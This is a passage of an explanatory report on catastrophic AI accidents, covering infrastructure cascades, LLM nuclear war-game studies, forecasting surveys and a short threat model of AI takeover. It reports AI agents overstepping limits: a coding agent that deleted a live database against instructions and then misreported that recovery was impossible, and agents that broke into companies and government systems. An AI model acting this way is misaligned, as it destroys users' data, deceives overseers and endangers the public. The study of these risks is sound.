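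A digital fault usually causes many deaths only if several things go wrong. The fault must spread, people must lose the backup for the failed system, and the failure must last long enough to exhaust their reserves. As an invented example, suppose one fault in 100 spreads, one in 20 of those leaves people without the backup, and one in 10 of those lasts long enough in bad weather to kill more than 50 people. Then one fault in 20,000 causes a mass-casualty event. If AI agents doubled the chance at each step, the figure would be one in 2,500, so modest changes at several steps could greatly change the overall risk.

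### What AI agents would change

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a hypothetical disaster in 2028 in which every agent does what its owner wanted. A bug disables a major internet provider, and companies' agents automatically rent servers from its competitors. Agents at those competitors mistake the rush for an attack and turn customers away. Companies then switch on their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars stop and block ambulances, and hundreds of people die.

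The scenario is presented as fiction, and its least plausible step is that the servers' electricity use causes blackouts. Many company servers draw power even when idle, and the work they take over would otherwise have used electricity in somebody else's datacentre. The earlier steps are more plausible because they only require agents to respond to one another faster than their owners can. Hundreds of deaths would also be realistic if the blackouts lasted for days in cold weather.

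An agent's speed would make little difference at the very end of a grid failure. No person could have intervened in the last 24 seconds in Spain, and an agent that reasons through each step might also have been too slow. The two hours of unstable voltage beforehand mattered more, as did the nearly two hours in Ohio in 2003 between the loss of the alarms and the collapse. An agent's mistakes during such a period could remove the margin that operators rely on. A good agent could also have prevented these blackouts, perhaps by connecting the remaining reactors in time in Spain or by noticing in Ohio that the alarms had failed.

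Agents would increase the number of identical systems, as CrowdStrike's software did, and an agent can also change its behaviour without a software update. If 50 utilities run the same model and a forecast of extreme cold leads every copy to postpone the same maintenance, engineers at each utility will see a reasonable local decision without seeing that the whole region has lost its spare capacity.

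Repairs are particularly dangerous because people often switch off protections to carry them out. The engineer who forgot to restore the monitoring program in 2003 made an ordinary human mistake. Jha and colleagues found that agents make similar mistakes when they meet small obstacles in office tasks. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. The customer recovered the data, but in a hospital, a false report that the backup was gone could lead staff to abandon a working system.

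The largest effect may be that the people who would have to take over during an outage lose practice, which would make the outage last longer.

### What limits the damage

Manual operation has worked well where people still knew how to do it. In December 2015, a cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and switched the equipment back on by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The attack came in winter, so an outage of several days might have been deadly. A utility with newer equipment and fewer field staff could have needed much longer.

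Many plants also keep the network that controls machinery separate from the one used for email and accounts. This limits what an agent on the office network can reach, but does not guarantee that the machinery keeps running. In May 2021, ransomware infected the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast. The company shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, although there was no evidence that the attack had reached the pipeline's controls. The 2026 intrusions by AI agents could have led to similar shutdowns if the victims had run essential services.

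Protective equipment is the strongest barrier against a sudden physical accident. A pressure relief valve opens regardless of what the control software does, and a relay can disconnect a power line in a fraction of a second. But each device usually protects only one tank, line or generator. In Spain, the combined action of these devices blacked out the country, and at Bhopal most of the protective equipment was out of service. An agent that schedules maintenance could weaken these protections without access to the controls, by allowing too many of them to be under repair at once.

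CrowdStrike sent the faulty update to all its customers at once, and afterwards it began releasing such updates in stages. A utility could limit a new version of an agent in the same way, starting with one substation in spring and adding the rest only after the agent had been through a winter.

### Where agents work now, and the official advice

No public register shows where AI agents operate in critical infrastructure. The known examples mostly involve paperwork and advice. California's grid operator has tested a language model that reads reports of planned outages, and PJM, the largest American grid operator, is working with Google on tools to process applications from new power stations faster. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses a language model to search its documents. In hospitals, the most common systems draft doctors' notes, and software suppliers are adding agents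 for appointments and billing.

Some AI controls machinery directly, although it is much narrower than a general-purpose agent. In early 2022, a program that had learned by trial and error ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Its makers, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR, reported that it kept the product within specification, and JSR later adopted it for regular use. A month without trouble at one column is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents, because FirstEnergy's alarm software had run for three million hours before its fault appeared.

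CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partners in seven countries, describes a similar division. Predictive models typically work close to the machinery, for example by spotting early signs of wear, while language models typically work in the business offices. The guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. It also recommends that plants:

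- send data out to an AI system without giving the system lasting access to the control network;
- require a person's involvement before AI actively controls equipment;
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control;
- train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, or their own senses.

The guidance covers the risks that operators lose manual skills and that problems escalate before anyone notices them. But its worked example, in which a fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures, lists only the risk of replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure is more dangerous, especially if the company has cut back on inspections because it trusts the predictions.

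*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. In one of its examples, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. In another, agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false results, which other agents accept as true.

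The advice seems right, but organizations may already be departing from it. According to the same document, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities", which are not low-risk tasks. CISA's guidance is voluntary, and the agency expects suppliers to build more AI into industrial devices, including AI that changes how those devices control equipment. An operator may therefore acquire such a system through a routine equipment replacement without deciding to adopt one.

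Regulators could ask each hospital, utility and chemical plant how many hours it can run safely with all its agents switched off, and then test the answer. The test should be held on an ordinary working day with the usual staff and last longer than the backup batteries. Utilities that serve cold or hot regions would also need to show that they could restore power before homes reached dangerous temperatures.

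## Escalation in simulated crises and past false alarms

A military crisis can keep growing for as long as each side responds to the other. In an escalation spiral, these responses lead to a conflict that neither side wanted. An AI system could contribute to such a spiral by making decisions, by advising the people who make them, or by breaking into a computer network at the wrong moment.

### How a crisis becomes a war nobody chose

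Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are in dispute over an island, and one of them loses contact with a military satellite. The satellite may have failed, or the rival may have disabled it. The first country spreads its bombers across more airfields so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The rival's analysts see fuelled bombers moving, as they would before an attack, and their government readies missiles that could hit the airfields within half an hour. The first country's leaders now have minutes to make a decision they would normally debate for days, which is too little time to find out that the satellite simply broke.

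The political scientist Robert Jervis described this pattern in 1976. Leaders tend to see their own precautions as obviously defensive and the other side's as hostile, so escalation can begin without hostile intent on either side.

Escalation spirals are hard to classify as accidents because every move in them is deliberate. An adviser, human or AI, could defend each move as prudent, although nobody chose the war. An AI agent that recommended moving bombers might even have foreseen some risk of war, but the deaths would still be unintended. A reviewer who checked the agent's recommendations one at a time would probably approve them all.

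An accidental nuclear war could also kill far more people than any other kind of accident. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and crops would fail. Some other modellers expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, but even a hundredth of that estimate would be 50 million deaths.

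### Early war games with language models

Researchers have used war games to test how language models handle such crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model lead eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from 2023 in three starting scenarios (peace, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

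All five models escalated at first, even from a peaceful start, and all tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. From a peaceful start, about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per simulation, since the eight countries together took nearly 600 actions in each one. In one case, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a country because that country had acquired nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear action. About 7% of its actions were nuclear.

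Rivera and colleagues noted that people in similar games tend to be more cautious, but their own study had no human players. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a war game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. The players advised the US president on a standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second round, they learned that a new AI weapon had misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews.

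GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Where the models differed from the experts, they were not always more aggressive. In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. The second round showed no clear pattern. Later papers sometimes cite the study as proof that models are more aggressive than experts, but its results don't support so strong a claim.

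Some of the findings should still worry a commander. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often. Describing everyone on a simulated team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no measurable difference to any model's choices. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, so they would be a poor substitute for real debate.

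### Newer models in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more capable models under more pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action, including a threat, carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by up to three steps on this scale. The opponent saw only the resulting action and could not tell it was an accident.

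In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. This count may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the higher levels are only threats to attack cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

| Model | Reached nuclear use or higher | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All-out nuclear wars |
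|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 2, both through accidents |

(The wins leave out three games in which a model played itself.)

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It reached the nuclear-use level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Its opponents had predicted restraint based on its earlier behavior, and were wrong. In the game about the survival of its government, it chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population.

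Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the players were also told that they faced destruction, which alone could explain extreme choices. But GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games about mining rights, where only money and technology were at stake. Time pressure therefore probably mattered, as it does in real escalation spirals.

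The models did not always de-escalate when they recognised an escalatory spiral. In one game, Claude reasoned that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations, and it de-escalated. In another, it wrote that they were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered several nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would invite challenges from every rival. The outcome also depended on which models were playing. Two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns in a territorial dispute without going beyond nuclear warnings, while Claude and Gemini, in the same scenario, escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns.

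Nobody appears to have published a replication of these games. The closest thing is a survey of models' advice by the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied which country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

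These rates look irreconcilable with Payne's, but part of the gap comes from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which makes about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the survey, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − (1 − 0.019)^31 ≈ 0.45

or 45%. Repetition can't explain all of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the survey, whereas its predecessor ordered nuclear strikes in Payne's games. The pressure and the rules of those games must account for much of the rest.

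The survey also found that the models gave inconsistent advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, the five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others, which an official who asked only once would not see. Models also recommended nuclear threats or strikes about three times as often when advising North Korea (31%) as when advising the United States (10%), although this may partly reflect the models' information about each country's real policy.

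### Objections to the war games

A model may treat a war game as fiction and give it a dramatic ending. To avoid this, Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but a model could easily guess that it was in one from country names like Red and Purple. Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, and the results did not change. This is weak evidence that newer models would also be unaffected, because they are better at noticing tests.

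A model that believes it is in a game is not necessarily safe. Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real company after deciding that the internet was simulated. An AI military adviser that mistook a real crisis for an exercise could be just as careless.

The rules of a game also influence its results. In Payne's games, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and the game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a model could destroy its opponent's cities and win. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under identical rules, so the rules did not determine their choices. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that they would use nuclear weapons as often if the rules counted deaths.

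Total escalation scores can also mislead about the risk of war. Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear action, then added up the points. From a peaceful start, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although GPT-4 took no violent action and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took more actions, including a lot of military posturing and non-violent escalation. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are more useful than the total score for judging the risk of war.

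A fixed menu might force a model into choices it would not otherwise make. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and across all topics the models proposed 40 alternatives. Most of these resembled a listed option with conditions attached, and only one had a nuclear element. The menu therefore seems to have distorted the survey only slightly, though the check was small.

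None of the games included a human commander, who might have rejected a model's advice. Rivera and colleagues respond that commanders may rely on an adviser that processes more information than they can, and approve its proposals with little thought. Experiments with real officers could show how much a commander helps, and Jensen and colleagues list such experiments as future work. Until then, the best evidence on how people respond to false warnings from machines comes from the Cold War.

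### Two false alarms

Early on November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without him on board. The apparent attack was data from a training tape that had entered the live warning system. Officers ended the alarm in about six minutes by checking directly with the warning satellites and radars, none of which had detected any missiles. The United States later built a facility for such tests that was separate from the live system.

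The Soviet alarm came in a worse political climate, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. On September 26, 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected none. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

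Historians disagree about how close the world came to war in 1983, because Petrov could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have waited for radar. But in both cases, the people involved had a second source of evidence that was independent of the faulty one. An AI system that combined every sensor into one assessment could remove this protection. Officers would have no independent way to check a wrong assessment unless they kept access to the raw readings and practised using them. A well-designed system could also help, for example by flagging that five missiles are too few to make sense as a first strike.

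These cases are a biased sample because nobody would be left to record a false alarm that caused an all-out war. Payne makes a similar point about the taboo against nuclear weapons, whose apparent strength rests on only 80 years of experience.

### Machines reacting to machines

People had minutes to think during the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. The stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 mostly involved computer programs reacting to one another within fractions of a second. According to the official report by two American regulators, a large investor used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows share prices. The program set its selling speed according to trading volume, regardless of price.

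High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, which made the investor's program sell faster. During one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Although every program was following its instructions, the Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Shares in some sound companies briefly traded for a cent.

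An automatic safeguard ended the fall in futures by suspending trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and most share prices were back to reasonable levels within about 15 minutes. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

The five-second pause worked because one exchange had the authority to stop all its traders at once. No one has that authority over two rival states, and a missile strike can't be undone. Military planners could still build pauses into their own systems, for instance by requiring a fixed delay before an AI agent responds to another country's move. But a general who fears a surprise attack will see a delay as a weakness, and each side would have to trust the other to keep it.

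### AI that decides and AI that advises

No nuclear-armed state is known to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. Automatic decisions are more common in conventional defence, where a ship may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries that relied heavily on automation misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

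Military use of AI advisers is already spreading. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 report that the US Department of Defense had tested five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. In March 2025, the department gave Scale AI a contract to bring AI agents into planning at its European and Indo-Pacific commands. Scale AI sells the kind of tool that its survey with CSIS examined, although the survey's results were not favorable to such tools. Payne writes that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, and expects them to use it for more urgent decisions, such as choosing targets.

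Whether an AI decides or only advises matters less when time is short. A president with six minutes to decide will probably consider only the options presented, and an AI adviser may have chosen them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will avoid decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

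In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision, although the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Both countries could honor the statement while using AI to interpret satellite images, predict the enemy's intentions and rank possible responses, so it would not prevent a machine from raising a false alarm, as happened in 1979. The statement also provided no means of checking compliance.

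### When a state mistakes an AI intrusion for an attack

An AI agent with no military role could also trigger escalation by breaking into a sensitive network. Governments have suspected the wrong culprit in intrusions before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into computers at American military bases. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the preparations. Within a few weeks, investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel.

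A similar mistake involving a nuclear power would be far more dangerous. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces, their command and control, or its warning systems. Defenders who find an intruder in one of these systems often can't tell whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing to disable the system.

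Suppose an American company's agent is looking for computing power and enters a Chinese military network without recognising what it is. The intrusion is skilful, comes from the United States, and happens during a dispute over Taiwan. The American government truthfully denies responsibility, but it would also deny an intrusion it had ordered. China then takes some of its own systems offline as a precaution, and American analysts notice that the systems have gone quiet. The two countries have begun to escalate, although neither government has used AI for any military decision.

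When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, neither the victim nor the developer knew for a time whose they were, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. The same breach of a rival's defence ministry would have been much harder to explain. No such breach by an AI agent is publicly known, and most intrusions between rivals lead to nothing worse than protests, because governments expect to be spied on. An intrusion would probably have to coincide with an existing crisis to cause a war.

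The United States and China announced a partial remedy after a summit in September 2026, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The announcement did not define an incident. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct line, still being established, on which either country could promptly warn the other, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

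Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would exclude the intrusion in the Taiwan example, which does no damage before the escalation begins. Triolo's would include it, but could produce so many warnings that officials stop reading them.

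The United States and China also have little trust in each other. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as an academic question and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Beijing might see a warning that an American agent has escaped as a cover story for espionage. The warning would be more convincing if it came before China discovered the intrusion and included enough technical detail for China to check it.

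A government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know of. Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their governments. If the agents in July had attacked a Chinese ministry, the American official on the line would have had nothing useful to say until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. Faster reporting would help in a crisis that develops over days, but in a false alarm like NORAD's, officers would still need to use their own sensors to determine within a few minutes whether the alarm was real.

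## How likely such accidents are, and how they differ from takeover

No AI agent is known to have caused a mass-casualty event, so the rate can't be estimated from past cases. Researchers have asked forecasters for estimates instead, and a rate can also be calculated by multiplying a series of assumed numbers. Both methods produce a very wide range of estimates, and most published forecasts combine accidents with misuse and takeover.

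### What forecasters expect

The closest published forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). It asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Most qualifying events would probably meet the threshold for deaths rather than damage, since NotPetya cost about $10 billion, a tenth of the amount required.

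Experts and superforecasters also agreed that, if such an event happened at all, it had a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A constant risk of about 4% a year would produce roughly the same numbers, which is odd because AI use is growing so fast. The forecasters may expect safety to improve about as quickly as use grows, or the medians of separate questions may be inconsistent with each other.

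A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers larger harms over a shorter period. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own ratings. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something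 intangible, such as democracy or privacy.

If organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts lowered both to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

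Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened its report on the survey with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", although it gave the full definition further down. The opening is misleading because a loss of $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, even if nobody died. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm would reach. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each life at $100,000, while American regulators typically value preventing one death at over $10 million, so the top level was probably easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths.

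Even with the extra precautions, no risk fell below 5%. That includes the risk of AI exposing users to toxic content, which is very unlikely to kill a million people in five years. The survey also doesn't measure risk at the threshold of 50 deaths, because one level of harm covered 1 to 99 casualties and the next went up to a million.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts have no track record as forecasters. Some volunteered for the survey, and all rated only the risks they knew about, so they may worry more than other specialists. The percentages also can't be combined into an overall probability. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but the experts never judged the risks together, and one disaster could easily count under several headings.

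The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament ran from June to October, before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now mostly of historical interest. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate. Both groups thought AI was much less likely to cause human extinction than to kill a tenth of humanity.

| Survey | Harm caused by AI | By | Estimate |
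|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| The same | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | Experts 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
| The same | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Experts 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 2030 | Up to 21.5%, depending on the risk |
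| 2022 tournament | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |

### Which of these answers are about accidents

None of these surveys has a question specifically about accidents or AI agents. An "AI-driven event" could be a self-driving bus crash or an attack by a terrorist using a chatbot. The Forecasting Research Institute examined which causes forecasters had in mind. They most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer mentioned transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Forecasters therefore seem to expect many accidents, but the published summary gives no probability for each cause, so the share of the 62% that belongs to accidents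 is unknown.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues separates misuse more clearly. Its category of weapons and cyberattacks covers only cases where a person uses the AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and malfunction. The categories closest to accidents are a lack of capability or robustness, and multi-agent risks, which include cascading failures as well as conflict and collusion.

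Another category, AI pursuing its own goals, ranges from reward hacking to seeking power. To explain a rating in this category, one expert imagined an AI that controls laboratory experiments and, while trying to solve a problem for people, creates a virus that leaks and kills humanity. That is an accident by the definition used here, but the category's average probability of about 17% combines such accidents with takeover.

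*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes six kinds of catastrophic risk along seven dimensions, including intent. Survey designers could improve their questions by also including intent, asking forecasters to divide each probability according to whether a person, an AI or nobody intended the deaths.

The superforecasters' answers weakly suggest that the two risks are separable. In 2022 they thought extinction from AI was about an eighth as likely as the AI experts did, but in 2026 they were slightly more worried than the experts about an event with 50 deaths. The panels and questions differed, but it seems people can be sceptical about extinction from AI and still expect AI to kill people on a smaller scale.

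### A rate from invented numbers

The other method is to break an accident into steps. Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose people run AI agents a billion times a year.

1. One run in 10,000 goes seriously out of bounds, which makes 100,000 runs.
2. One in 1,000 of those reaches a safety-critical system, which leaves 100.
3. One in 100 of those gets past the system's defences, which leaves one.
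4. One in 100 of those kills more than 50 people.

The result is 0.01 mass-casualty events a year, or one a century. The chance of at least one in a decade is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 10) ≈ 0.095

or about 10%.

These inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all four proportions are three times too low, the true rate is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times higher, or 0.81 a year, which is about eight such disasters a decade. If all four are three times too high, the true rate is about one in 8,100 years. The first proportion alone could vary widely, since the rates of unauthorised action in the 2026 tests ranged from one in 12 to one in 23,500.

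The number of runs will also change. If it doubled every year while the proportions stayed the same, the expected number of events over ten years would be about 10 instead of 0.1. To keep the yearly rate constant, developers and operators would have to halve the risk per run every year.

Multiplying averages is also accurate only if the steps are independent. A plant that supervises its agents badly may neglect its valves too, so agents would tend to act outside their limits at the sites with the weakest defences. The real rate would then be higher than the product of the averages.

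Making one proportion four times higher would bring this calculation into line with the forecasters' 4% a year, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure. For example, nobody has published how many agent runs reach safety-critical systems, but utilities and hospitals could count them.

The absence of disasters so far rules out only rates above about 1.5 a year. If disasters occur at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of two years without one is e^(−2r), which is 20% for a rate of 0.81 and 98% for a rate of 0.01. The record is therefore about five times as likely under the lower rate, which is only weak evidence for it.

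### How large the accidents might be

The rate says nothing about whether an accident kills 60 people or 60 million. In many kinds of disaster, a few very large events account for most of the deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and a common simple model is

P(deaths above x) = (50/x)^a

Here P is the share of mass-casualty events that kill more than x people, where x is 50 or more. A smaller value of a means that more of these events are very large. The share that kill more than 5 million people is 0.3% if a is 0.5 and 0.001% if a is 1.

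The median death toll hardly differs between the two cases, at 200 if a is 0.5 and 100 if a is 1. But with a cap of 8 billion deaths, the average event would kill about 1.3 million people if a is 0.5, more than 1,000 times the average of about 1,000 if a is 1. An investigator with records of the first five accidents might be unable to tell which case applied.

In a 2018 study of wars between states, Aaron Clauset found a tail exponent of about 0.5 for the larger wars. Industrial accidents should have a lighter tail, because a burst tank can only kill the people its gas reaches. Most accidents with AI agents might happen at plants, hospitals and utilities, but most of the expected deaths might come from epidemics and wars, which can keep growing after the original error is over.

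The experts' forecasts of global catastrophe are much higher than the model implies. A 62% chance by 2050 corresponds to about one expected event. Even if a is 0.5, only one event in 4,000 would kill a tenth of humanity, so the chance of that by 2050 would be about 0.02%. The experts put it at 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress, which is 40 to 200 times higher. Unless the tail is even heavier than that of wars, they must expect most global catastrophes from AI to have causes other than unusually large accidents of the same kind. Takeover and engineered weapons are the obvious candidates.

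### What takeover needs

For AI systems to take over, they must be able to gain lasting control, have a motive to do so, and judge that an attempt would succeed. The chance of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probabilities are 50%, 10% and 20% over some period. The chance of an attempt is then 1%. If the AIs know that they would fail without human workers, the third probability might fall to 2%, and the chance of an attempt to 0.1%.

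The same knowledge barely changes the accident rate of 0.01 a year, because none of the steps leading to an accident requires an agent to want anything from humanity or expect to win. Its effect on takeover ends if AI becomes self-sufficient, and depends on the AIs judging their own prospects correctly. An AI that overestimated itself could attempt a hopeless takeover and still kill many people.

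Accidents can be more likely than a takeover and still kill fewer people on average. For example, if an accident that kills 1,000 people had a 1% chance of happening each year, and a takeover that kills all 8 billion people had a 0.01% chance, the accident would be 100 times more likely. But the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year from the accident and 800,000 from the takeover.

That ranking depends on the numbers used. If accidents had the heavier tail, with an average of 1.3 million deaths each, their expected toll would be about 13,000 deaths a year. The takeover would still have a higher expected toll if its annual chance were 0.01%, but not if it were 0.0001%, which would give 8,000 deaths a year. Nobody knows how heavy the tail of accident deaths is, or how likely a takeover is, well enough to say which expected toll is larger.

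Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.1%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.07%).

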